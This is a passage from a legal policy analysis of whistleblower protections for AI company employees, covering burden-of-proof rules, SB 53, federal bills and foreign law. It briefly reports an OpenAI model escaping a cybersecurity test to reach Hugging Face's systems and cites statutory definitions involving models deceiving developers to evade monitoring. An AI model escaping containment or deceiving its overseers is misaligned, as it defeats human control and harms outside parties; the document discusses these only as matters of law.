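The best evidence that the cost of retaliation affects reporting comes from unemployment insurance. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that employees filed more complaints about their workplaces with the safety regulator after large increases in unemployment benefits, which make dismissal less costly. The effect was concentrated in firms with weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation is more likely. Both findings are what one would expect if fear of dismissal had been keeping people quiet.

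A better chance of winning compensation also reduces the expected financial loss from dismissal, so the finding gives some support to the contributing-factor test. But unemployment benefits require no proof of retaliation and usually start within weeks, while a retaliation award may take years or never come. The study therefore supports interim relief, such as keeping a dismissed employee on the payroll, more directly than it supports an easier test. It also doesn't show how a well-paid engineer would respond, since unemployment benefits replace only a small fraction of her pay and none of her equity.

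*The Incentives Matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) used experimental surveys of a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees to compare legal incentives, including protection from retaliation, a duty to report, a monetary reward and a penalty for staying silent. Rewards sometimes led to less reporting, perhaps because payment makes a moral act look mercenary.

In *Whistleblowing*, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) ran a laboratory experiment in which participants could report misconduct to an authority that could punish it. Fines for insiders who kept quiet and rewards for those who reported both made reporting more likely. So did a simple command to report, even though a command does nothing for someone who later suffers retaliation. If the same is true at work, an AI company could get more warnings from its evaluators just by telling them in writing that it expects them to report concerns.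 But the participants weren't risking their careers, and a command may have less effect on people who are.

Neither experiment varied what an employee would have to prove to win a retaliation case. Feldman and Lobel compared protection only as a whole, so their results cannot show whether a but-for rule and a contributing-factor test affect reporting differently.

### Federal employees before and after 1989

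The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, surveyed them in 1983 and again in late 1992. The Whistleblower Protection Act, which introduced the contributing-factor test, took effect between the surveys, in July 1989. The Board's *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993) reports that more than 13,000 employees answered the second survey. The table combines its results with two 1983 figures on why employees stayed silent, which GAO later quoted.

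| | 1983 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported illegal or wasteful activity they had seen | 30% | 50% |
| Of those who kept quiet: thought nothing would be done | 53% | 59% |
| Of those who kept quiet: feared reprisal | 37% | 33% |
| Of those identified as having reported: experienced reprisal or a threat of it | 24% | 37% |

Reporting rose by 20 percentage points. The Board thought the 1989 Act might have helped, and also pointed to new management programmes that encouraged staff to identify problems. Besides changing the burden of proof, the Act gave employees a new right of appeal and made the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates their complaints of reprisal, an independent agency. Two surveys nine years apart cannot show how much each of these changes contributed to the rise.

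Few employees knew enough about the new test for it to have directly changed their minds about speaking up. GAO's fact sheet *Whistleblower Protection* (July 1992) reported a survey of 1,055 federal employees. About 83 per cent were at least somewhat aware that a law protected whistleblowers, but about 73 per cent had only some knowledge, or none, of how it protected them. Hardly any of that 73 per cent can have known that Congress had replaced "significant factor" with "contributing factor". If the Act encouraged them, it was probably because they had heard that a law protected whistleblowers.

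In the Board's own survey, employees who thought their rights would help them against retaliation were no more likely to have reported than those who did not. The exception was those who also knew their rights very well, who reported more often. Knowledge and confidence may both be necessary, or people who have decided to report may then read up on their rights.

In 2010 the Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed more than 40,000 federal employees (*Blowing the Whistle*, 2011). Among those who agreed that their agency had taught them their rights, 74 per cent thought the protections against reprisal adequate, compared with 14 per cent among those whose agency had not. Nearly all of these employees worked under the same burden of proof, so the test cannot explain the 60-point gap. Training might explain it, though agencies that train their staff well probably treat them better in other ways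 too.

### How much silence a better test could end

We can use the reasons people give for keeping quiet to estimate roughly the most that any protection from retaliation could achieve. In 1992, half of those who saw wrongdoing did not report it, and a third of that half, or about 17 in every hundred witnesses, gave fear of retaliation as a reason. If a new law had persuaded all of them to report, the reporting rate would have risen from 50 to 67 per cent. The real increase would be smaller, because people could give several reasons, and some of the 17 must also have thought that nothing would be done.

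Later answers are consistent with this. In 2010 the Board asked employees what would worry them, at least to some extent, if they saw wrongdoing the next day. Seventy-four per cent worried about having enough proof, and 58 per cent worried that the event might not amount to fraud, waste, abuse, unlawful behaviour or a danger. Only 37 per cent worried about being suspended, demoted or fired. An engineer whose company skipped an evaluation without breaking any law could easily worry that the event does not qualify, and an easier causation test would not resolve that worry.

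Danger seems to be a strong motive for reporting. In 1992, 78 per cent of employees who had seen colleagues tolerate a threat to public health or safety reported it, compared with 35 per cent of those who had seen someone use an official position for personal benefit. AI staff who fear a catastrophe may likewise raise their concerns with a manager, whatever the law is.

Of the federal employees who saw wrongdoing in 1992, 36 per cent told their immediate supervisor, 2 per cent told Congress and fewer than 1 per cent told the Office of Special Counsel. A better test might have the most effect on reports made outside the organisation, which are rarer and which employees are more likely to discuss with a lawyer. The surveys do not show whether people who told only a supervisor would have gone further if they had felt safer.

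The figures offer some evidence that the easier test did not restrain employers. The share of identified whistleblowers who reported reprisal or threats rose from 24 per cent in 1983 to 37 per cent in 1992, and was still 36 per cent in 2010. An effective deterrent should have lowered it. The figures reflect employees' own impressions, and the additional people who spoke up after 1989 may have had more hostile managers than those who had felt safe enough to speak before. But nothing in them suggests that agencies became more careful.

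### What AI staff know about their rights

Evidence from AI companies is much thinner. *Call on AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, a public appeal, drew on interviews with current and former insiders at frontier companies. It reported that many employees did not know, understand or trust their companies' internal reporting systems. One said, "I'm not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures". The appeal gave no count of such employees, and people who agree to talk to campaigners about whistleblowing may be unusually dissatisfied. Still, employees who do not know their own company's procedure are unlikely to know the difference between a but-for cause and a contributing factor.

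An AIWI survey open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta could provide firmer figures. It covers what concerns people might raise, what stops them and which channels they could use, and was still collecting answers in June 2026. The volunteers who respond will not represent all staff, and comparing companies will be difficult because every question is optional, including the one about the employer. The survey could still show whether staff worry more about their equity, their confidentiality agreements or being ignored. It could also test Sayidali and colleagues' suspicion that remaining OpenAI staff learned from a dismissal there to keep quiet.

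### Whether an easier test invites false reports

Justice Kennedy warned in *Nassar* that an easier test would attract employees who complain only to protect themselves. An employee could abuse the test by inventing or exaggerating a danger, or by giving a sincere warning and later wrongly blaming it for her dismissal. The evidence on these two kinds of abuse comes from different sources.

The 1989 Act again provides the closest thing to a test of how burden-of-proof rules affect unfounded claims of retaliation. Complaints of reprisal to the Office of Special Counsel doubled from 257 in fiscal year 1989 to 514 in 1990. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (1992), an October report with the same title as the July fact sheet, compared complaints handled under the old law with those handled under the new one.

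| | Old law | 1989 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 736 | 1,492 |
| Sent for investigation after screening | 24.9% | 23.2% |
| Ended in corrective action or another favourable result | 5.8% | 6.3% |

If most of the additional complaints had been baseless, the share that passed screening should have dropped sharply. It fell by less than two percentage points, which could be chance. The share that succeeded is harder to interpret because an easier test would raise it and weaker complaints would lower it, and both may have happened.

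GAO's figures also disappointed supporters of the Act. GAO concluded that employees found reprisal as hard to prove as before, mostly because they lacked evidence linking it to their disclosures. The Special Counsel, Kathleen Day Koch, objected that her office now obtained corrective action in 35 per cent of the complaints it investigated, up from 11 per cent. GAO answered that she had grouped complaints by year rather than by the law that governed them. The rate was 23.5 per cent under the old law and only 27.2 per cent under the new one. At least 20 of the 43 successes under the old law came after September 1989, so the office was also winning more for people who still had to meet the harder test. Its new independence may explain that, or the office may have been finishing older cases.

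Koch also complained that the totals included claims filed "to shield the complainant" from the consequences of poor performance or misconduct, but her office could not say how many such claims there were. Kennedy described the same kind of employee two decades later in *Nassar*.

Weak complaints were common long before Congress eased the burden of proof. GAO's *Whistleblower Complainants Rarely Qualify for Office of the Special Counsel Protection* found at least one defect in every file in a sample of 76 closed reprisal complaints. GAO's *Office of the Special Counsel Merit Systems Protection Board*, a summary of testimony from the same period, described most of the complaints as minor disputes with supervisors or personal objections to policy. The harder test had not discouraged these people from complaining, probably because few of them knew what it required. That ignorance also keeps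 an easier test from reassuring honest employees, so it should keep dishonest employees from being tempted by one.

According to the Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Delivers Exceptional Performance in Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), complaints of prohibited personnel practices, a category that includes reprisal, rose from 4,017 to more than 6,570 in one year. The contributing-factor test had by then been in force for over 35 years, so the rise does not by itself show that the law has become too generous.

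Evidence on whether the reports are true is more favourable to whistleblowers. In Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's study, the extra complaints that followed a rise in unemployment benefits came with more violations and penalties, so many of them must have had substance. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, examined the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue over fraud against the government and keep part of the money recovered. Court decisions that increased the financial incentive led to more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them. If the larger incentive had mainly attracted opportunists, that share should have fallen.

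These findings concern reports that a regulator can check against an accounting record or a safety rule. An evaluator who warns that a model may help someone build a weapon is making a forecast, and an investigation may never show whether she was right. An employee who wanted to fake a concern to gain legal protection would find it easier to exaggerate that kind of warning than to invent a missing guard rail.

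In 2020, Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider published a laboratory experiment in which unproductive employees who feared dismissal could make fraudulent claims. When protection was easy to get because it depended on what participants said they believed, they made more truthful reports but also more fraudulent ones. The fraudulent reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence of the misconduct itself. Stricter protection, which depended on the facts, reduced these problems.

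That experiment varied which reports the law protected. No employee in it lost because she could not prove her employer's reasons, so it does not show that an easier causation test would have the same drawback. It is relevant to how AI legislation should define a protected report. The engineer's report could meet even a fact-based definition, since the company's records would show that her colleagues had skipped the evaluation. A colleague who reported a well-founded fear about a future model might not be protected under that definition.

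### An experiment on the rule itself

Researchers could fill much of this gap with an inexpensive survey that describes the skipped evaluation to engineers at AI companies and asks whether they would tell their manager, a regulator or nobody. Each engineer would also receive one of three descriptions of the law at random: the pretext test with but-for causation, the contributing-factor test, or only a statement that retaliation is illegal. If the third group answered like the second, the existence of a law would matter more than its terms.

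The researchers should also vary, independently of the test, whether an employee who wins her case can recover her equity. In the earlier example, the easier test is worth more than three times as much to her when she can. If the researchers described only the test to participants, they might miss an effect that appears when better odds come with a larger award.

Participants should then estimate the engineer's chance of dismissal and her chance of winning. Without those estimates, a null result could mean either that participants misunderstood the rule or that they understood it but thought the improvement too small to matter. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers could tell half of each group the odds directly, for instance that 20 or 35 employees in a hundred would win.

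A second version of the story could check for strategic reports by giving the engineer a recent poor performance review and only a vague suspicion that someone skipped an evaluation. If an easier test increased reports of the documented lapse but not of the vague suspicion, that would answer Kennedy's worry. If it increased both equally, his worry would look much stronger.

Such a study would need about 400 people in each group to detect a rise in reporting from 50 to 60 per cent, and nearly 1,600 in each to detect a rise from 50 to 55 per cent. Because the effect could be small, the researchers would probably also have to recruit software engineers from outside the frontier companies. AIWI could run a smaller version straight away by showing half of its respondents a paragraph on SB 53's contributing-factor test before asking all of them what would stop them from speaking up.

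People's answers about a hypothetical story are a poor guide to what they do with $2 million at stake. A laboratory game with real money would help a little. One participant would play an employee who can report a danger, another a manager who can dismiss her, and a third a judge who applies one of the two tests to incomplete evidence. Unlike a survey, the game would show whether managers dismiss fewer people when they carry the burden of proof. The earlier arithmetic suggests that most of the benefit would come from this reduction in dismissals.

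Reports that staff actually make would be better evidence still. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) examines how tips to OSHA change after the agency issues press releases about its enforcement actions. A state agency could adapt that method by explaining the contributing-factor test to staff at some randomly chosen employers a few months before others. If reports rose at the employers that heard first, the agency would learn that explaining the test increases reporting. To learn whether the test itself matters, it would have to tell staff at some employers only that the law forbids retaliation.

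## Which laws protect warnings about dangers that are not illegal?

Causation matters in the engineer's case only if some law protects her warning. Many employees fail to meet this earlier requirement, as they did in the early Sarbanes-Oxley cases.

Her overall chance of winning is the chance that a law covers her report, multiplied by her chance of winning if it does. Suppose, as before, that her chance of winning a covered case is 30 per cent under a but-for rule and 45 per cent under the contributing-factor test. If a court is only 50 per cent likely to treat her report as protected, her overall chance is 15 per cent under the but-for rule and 22.5 per cent under the contributing-factor test. Better coverage can help her as much as an easier test, because raising the chance of protection from 50 to 75 per cent also lifts her overall chance under the but-for rule to 22.5 per cent.

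Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, according to Sayidali and colleagues, who name New York as the exception. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, has the same limit. SB 53 added protection for some warnings about lawful dangers, but only if the danger is very large and the warning comes from certain employees.

### Who counts as a covered employee

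The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects warnings about lawful dangers only if they come from a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to injury, death or property loss
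- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around monitoring in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

LawAI thinks a court could read the definition broadly enough to include anyone with some responsibility for information security, because the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risks.

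The definition covers people responsible for the *risk* of these incidents, even if none has happened. It therefore does not impose the requirement that Luskin (2025) objects to in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, that a concern must result in such dramatic events before an employee can report it. Luskin's stronger objection is that the law leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees whose work does not directly address these risks.

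If the engineer runs safety evaluations, she should be covered under either reading. If she maintains training software and heard about the skipped evaluation over lunch, she is probably not covered under the narrow reading and may not be covered under the broad one.

A notice from her employer may help the engineer show that SB 53 covered her. The law requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, and one way to comply is to send a written notice each year that every covered employee acknowledges. A company that sent her this notice would struggle to argue later that she was not covered. A company can avoid creating this evidence by putting up a poster instead.

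The employer must also be a frontier developer, meaning it has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. The list has probably grown since, as companies have trained larger models. Once a company qualifies, its covered employees can warn about any of its foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data), including those below the computing threshold.

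### How large the danger must be

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the company's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes in a single incident. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

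- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision
- evading the control of its developer or user.

LawAI complains that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. This is true if nobody else is hurt, but serious injuries count towards the same total, so a risk of 49 deaths and two serious injuries would qualify. The requirement that a single incident cause all the harm may exclude more cases, such as LawAI's example of a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels at different times.

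SB 53 sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability, beyond requiring that the risk be foreseeable and material. The table shows how this affects three hypothetical warnings, each about a model that could evade its developer's control.

| What the employee fears | Expected deaths | Does it meet the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| A 1 in 1,000 chance of one incident that kills a million people | 1,000 | Yes, if a court considers the risk material |
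| A near-certain incident that kills 40 people | 40 | No, unless it also seriously injures at least 11 others |
| Near-certain deaths of 200 people in separate incidents | 200 | No |

Such a threshold keeps ordinary product complaints out of a law about catastrophes. But it requires an employee to estimate casualties before anything has happened, and LawAI worries that this will deter people who are unsure. The law requires only reasonable cause to believe that the risk is foreseeable and material, although Luskin writes that whistleblowers would have to show that it is. A court should therefore ask whether the employee's estimate made sense given what she knew, even if the company later proves her wrong.

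In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and told the government. Under SB 53, the employee could easily establish the type of conduct, because the model evaded control and attacked another company's computers. But it would be hard to argue that a break-in at one software platform would injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property, and SB 53 doesn't count falls in the value of equity as property loss. The employee would have to argue that the same weakness could lead to much greater harm.

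Whether section 1107.1 protects the engineer's warning depends on what the skipped evaluation was for. If it was meant to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, her warning concerns one of the listed dangers. She still has a problem, because without the test nobody knows how dangerous the model is. Her best argument is that the company required the test because it took the danger seriously, perhaps after worrying results from an earlier model. If the test was for biased hiring advice, the section does not protect her warning.

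### Whom she can tell

SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The engineer told her manager, who qualifies as someone with authority over her.

Luskin finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the country's. This should matter little, because the US Attorney General is a federal authority anyway. Another part of SB 53 also requires the Attorney General to report each year to the California legislature on what covered employees have disclosed, which only makes sense for the state official. Luskin's question about Congress is harder, because a court might not treat a single member as a "federal authority".

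More surprisingly, section 1107.1 does not list California's Office of Emergency Services, although companies must report critical safety incidents there and it is the obvious place to take a warning about AI safety. An employee who reports a lawful danger to that office instead of the Attorney General may lose her protection. The list also leaves out journalists and colleagues who have no authority over the employee or the problem.

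The Attorney General's annual reports begin on 1 January 2027. Their anonymised totals should show whether anyone is using the new protection to report concerns to the state. The totals will not include concerns raised with managers, like the engineer's.

### The burden of proof in section 1107.1(g)

If SB 53 protects the engineer's report, section 1107.1(g) applies the contributing-factor test. To use the same-action defence, the company must show that it would have dismissed her anyway "for legitimate, independent reasons".

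The word "independent" in SB 53 could help the engineer. Suppose the company found the log of the document she shared only because it was investigating her report. Under the federal approach in *Marano*, the company could still win by proving that it would have dismissed her had it learned of the document another way. The engineer could argue that a reason the company discovered through her report is not independent of it. The company would answer that the test also depends on what would have happened without the report, and that she shared the document either way. No court appears to have decided the point under SB 53.

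The engineer could also be hurt by the wording of the first step, which requires proof that "an activity proscribed by this section" contributed to the dismissal. SB 53 proscribes retaliation, so read literally, the phrase would make her prove that retaliation contributed. Showing that her report set off an innocent search would not be enough. The same sentence in the law also asks what would have happened without the "activities protected", which suggests that the legislature meant the report. The wording could still be litigated, since UBS spent years litigating smaller differences.

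The paragraph also applies only in "a civil action", while the next paragraph, on injunctions, covers civil actions and administrative proceedings. An employee who takes her complaint to a state agency may have to argue that the same burdens of proof apply there.

A court can grant the engineer a temporary injunction on reasonable cause, and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. But the injunction cannot stop the company from dismissing someone for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". The company would say the shared document was unrelated, so a judge might have to form a view on causation at the start of the case.

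### How a lapse becomes a violation

SB 53 also helps employees by making some safety lapses illegal. It requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, how it reviews the results before releasing a model, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally.

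Any employee with reasonable cause to believe that this has happened can report it to any government agency under section 1102.5, even if she is not a covered employee. She does not need to predict more than 50 casualties. LawAI considers this increase in reportable issues the major success of SB 53's whistleblower provisions.

The same skipped evaluation can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on what the company published:

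| What the company published | Is skipping the evaluation a violation? |
|---|---|
| "We run this evaluation before every release" | Yes, if it releases the model without the evaluation |
| "We run evaluations where appropriate" | Probably not |
| Nothing about this evaluation, which only an internal rule requires | No |
| A report summarising the results of an evaluation that nobody ran | Yes, if the statement is materially false or misleading |

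The engineer's case is in the third row. Her position would improve if the company later published the report in the fourth row. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, and forbids materially false statements about those risks. The company could defend a false statement if it was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. That defence would be hard to sustain if she had already told her manager that nobody had run the test. But if the company broke the law only after dismissing her, her earlier warning would still not count as a report of a violation.

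Since each company writes its own framework, it influences how much its staff can report. Employees can enforce a precise promise by reporting a breach, but a vague promise creates little duty to enforce. Lawyers who want to limit their client's exposure therefore have a reason to recommend vague wording. SB 53 limits this by listing what a framework must address, but it does not specify how many tests the framework must promise. A company can also drop a promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

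Developers' other duties widen what employees can report. For example, developers must disclose most critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must disclose it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. LawAI points out that an employee who reasonably believes the company has missed a deadline can report that failure, and in doing so reveal the incident itself.

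### The federal bill's danger clause

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover far more people than section 1107.1 and has no casualty threshold. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI violation" or a security flaw that could let someone steal an advanced AI system. An AI violation includes breaches of federal law and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

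Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the wording about an employer's response to a danger. They call this wording unprecedented in federal whistleblowing law and predict that courts will need years to settle what an "appropriate" response is. They also argue that the employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response, and that an employer could point to any cosmetic measure as proof that it had responded.

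They overstate the second burden. The bill also protects reports of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" is a violation, so she would have to show only that she had good reason to think the response was inadequate, not that it was. She would still need two reasonable beliefs instead of one. If a judge is 80 per cent likely to accept her belief about the danger and, having accepted it, 70 per cent likely to accept her belief about the response, her report has a 56 per cent chance of protection. Without the disputed words, it would have an 80 per cent chance. In this example, deleting them would improve her overall chances by about 43 per cent, nearly as much as the 50 per cent improvement from changing the causation test in the earlier figures.

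The wording is worst for the first person who notices a danger. If an evaluator discovers that a model can help design a pathogen and tells her manager the same day, the company has not yet failed to respond, so on a literal reading her report is unprotected. The same report made a month later, after the company had done nothing, would be protected. This gives staff a reason to wait, which a law meant to encourage early warnings should not do.

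The problem is smaller for the engineer. The company's rule required an evaluation because of a possible danger, and her colleagues skipped it, so she can describe the skipped evaluation as the failure to respond. The word "may" also helps her, since the bill covers dangers that AI "may pose". The company would probably reply that a skipped evaluation is not itself a specific danger.

The wording may have been deliberate. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) describes the bill as protecting disclosures of "failures to respond to substantial dangers". The sponsors may have wanted to give companies a chance to fix problems before reports of those problems became protected. If so, Congress could do this more safely by protecting the first internal warning unconditionally and considering the company's response only when someone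 reports outside the company.

The bill's protection for reporting legal violations also covers only federal law, so reporting a breach of SB 53, a state law, would not qualify. Gitau and colleagues propose adding state laws on AI. Without that change, an employee who reports that her company violated its safety framework would have to rely on the bill's danger clause.

### A gap in the bill's burden of proof

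The bill takes its burdens of proof from section 42121(b), the aviation provision that also supplies the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's contributing-factor test, but applies them only to a complaint "filed with the Secretary of Labor". If the Secretary has not decided within 180 days, the employee can sue in federal court. The bill's paragraph on lawsuits covers only jury trials and time limits, whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has a separate sentence applying the same burdens in court.

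A company could therefore argue that the contributing-factor test stops applying once the case leaves the Department of Labor. The bill forbids retaliation "because of" a report, and the Supreme Court read similar words in *Nassar* to require but-for causation. A judge might reject this argument, since it would be odd for the law to become harder on employees because the Department was slow. But OSHA has often taken longer than 180 days, so many employees could end up in court, and adding one sentence to the bill to apply the test there would remove the doubt.

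The borrowed procedure, section 42121(b), also gives an employee only 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor. The bill allows years to file a lawsuit, but she can sue only after making that complaint. Someone who relied on the longer period could lose her claim before anyone considered why her employer dismissed her. Congress should also set a longer deadline for the complaint.

### Where the federal proposals stand

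Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. He chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee has jurisdiction over the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Twenty-two groups wrote to the HELP Committee's chairman in support of the bill.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as must-pass. They say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but the original bill already covers independent contractors. Neither the bill nor the amendment had become law when they wrote.

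The third proposal, the Great American AI Act, could leave some Californians with less protection than they have now. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. They had not formally introduced it then, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and Sayidali and colleagues still called it a draft in August. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

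The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft describes protection only for "lawfully reporting a violation of federal AI law". It does not mention dangers that are not illegal or the burden of proof, although the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presents the draft as making leading state whistleblower laws a national standard. The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically target the development of AI models.

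It is debatable whether the draft federal law would override SB 53's whistleblower section, which regulates employment but applies only to companies that develop frontier models. If it did, a covered employee could lose her protection for warning about a lawful catastrophic danger. Section 1102.5 should survive because it applies to every industry. The draft would also require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, so breaking one would become a federal violation. That would help an employee in Texas a good deal, but one in San Francisco who warns about a lawful danger might be worse off under the draft.

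A separate House effort has focused on containing AI systems. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September markup of the FRONTIER Act, in which a committee would amend the bill, with new language prompted by the Hugging Face incident.

### How judges read "substantial and specific danger"

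The phrase in Grassley's bill comes from the law that protects federal employees. Gitau and colleagues count three decades of rulings on the phrase. The leading case concerned Teresa Chambers, whom the Interior Department removed as chief of the US Park Police after she told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that her force had too few officers to keep parks and parkways safe.

In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit said to consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. Harm that could happen only in speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify. Chambers had described at least one concrete danger, saying that traffic accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of four. In 2011, the Merit Systems Protection Board ordered the department to reinstate her.

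The same court had been less receptive in *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999). A prison psychologist had warned about inadequate arrangements for watching suicidal inmates, and the judges considered the danger too speculative.

These rulings support Sayidali and colleagues' claim that courts have not required a catastrophe. Chambers, for example, was warning about road accidents. But the first two considerations fit poorly with many concerns about frontier AI. A researcher who fears that a future model might escape human control is describing a very serious harm that may be unlikely and years away. Seriousness is the hard part to show under SB 53, but probability and timing could be harder to show under the federal phrase.

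An evaluator with test results is in a better position than one with a general worry, because she can name the model, the capability and perhaps the release date. The engineer falls between the two. She knows the model and its planned release date, but her colleagues failed to collect the results that would make the danger specific. A judge who followed *Herman* closely could rule against her because she lacks them.

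### New York

New York already uses a version of the federal phrase in a law that covers private employees. Since January 2022, section 740 of its Labor Law has protected employees who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct either breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Before then, it protected them only if the employer had actually broken the law and the violation created such a danger.

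The section covers former employees and many independent contractors. It sets no minimum number of casualties, and LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough. It also applies whether or not reporting is part of the employee's job, which matters to evaluators because their job includes writing warnings. Before going to a public body, an employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, as the engineer has already done.

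Section 740's weak point is causation. It forbids retaliation "because" of a report, and federal judges in New York generally apply the pretext test. As a result, an AI researcher in Manhattan has to prove more than one in San Francisco to show that a report caused the retaliation, although the Manhattan researcher's report is more likely to be protected.

On the earlier figures of 30 and 45 per cent, California is better for the engineer only if her chance of coverage there is more than two-thirds of her chance in New York. If she had a 75 per cent chance of coverage in New York, she would need a chance of more than 50 per cent in California. A member of a biosecurity evaluation team might easily exceed that. Someone who works on another product, or who fears harm to 30 people, would do better in New York despite the harder test.

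### Britain and the European Union

British law protects a worker who reasonably believes that "the health or safety of any individual" is likely to be endangered and that telling someone is in the public interest. No one has to have broken a law, and one person in danger is enough. The word "likely" may be an obstacle. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), which concerned a possible breach of a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read it to mean more probable than not. An AI researcher who thinks a disaster has a 2 per cent chance would have to argue that people can be in danger even when harm is improbable. The argument is reasonable, because most people use the word "danger" that way. If she loses her job, she must also meet the principal-reason test.

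The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety and public health. It defines a breach to include conduct that defeats the object or purpose of the rules, so an employee can report some evasions that are technically lawful. The directive does not cover dangers that no rule addresses, although member states can offer broader protection.

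The EU's AI Act makes this limit less important by extending the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. It also requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models and to reduce the "systemic risks" they pose. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. In Paris, the engineer might therefore be reporting a breach of law if the Act required the skipped evaluation, and she would then have the presumption of retaliation on her side. Like SB 53's rules on frameworks, the Act helps whistleblowers by making some dangerous lapses illegal.

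### The railway precedent

American railway workers have a combination of legal protections that AI staff lack. The Federal Railroad Safety Act protects an employee who reports "a hazardous safety or security condition" in good faith, even if the hazard breaks no rule, and it sets no minimum number of people who must be at risk. The Act also applies the burdens of proof in section 42121(b), so a track inspector who warns about a lawful but dangerous crossing can use the contributing-factor test.

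This combination does not seem to have produced a flood of claims under the Act. OSHA closed about 220 railway complaints a year in fiscal years 2018 to 2023. That figure includes complaints about other subjects, such as reporting injuries, so the number about hazards must be lower.

A railway hazard is usually easier to check than an AI hazard because an inspector can visit the site. That is a reason for an AI law to require reasonable belief as well as good faith, but it does not explain why an AI employee should have to foresee more than 50 casualties when a railway worker can report a hazard that threatens one person.

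### What each law protects

The table assumes that the engineer works where each law applies.

| Law | Protection when no law is broken | Causation rule | The engineer's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, section 1107.1 | Covered employees' warnings of certain catastrophic dangers | Contributing factor | Protected only if she works on these risks and the evaluation concerned one |
| California, section 1102.5 | None, but breaking a published framework is a violation | Contributing factor | Protected only if she reasonably believed the lapse broke the framework or another law |
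| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Contributing factor at the Department of Labor; not stated for lawsuits | Probably protected if she had good reason to think the model dangerous |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | None mentioned in the official summary | None mentioned in the official summary | Protected if the lapse broke federal AI law |
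| New York, section 740 | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Pretext test | Probably protected, but she must prove pretext |
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Contributing factor | Not covered, because she is not a federal employee |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Likely danger to any individual's health or safety | Principal reason for a dismissal; material influence for lesser harms | Probably protected, but her report must be the principal reason |
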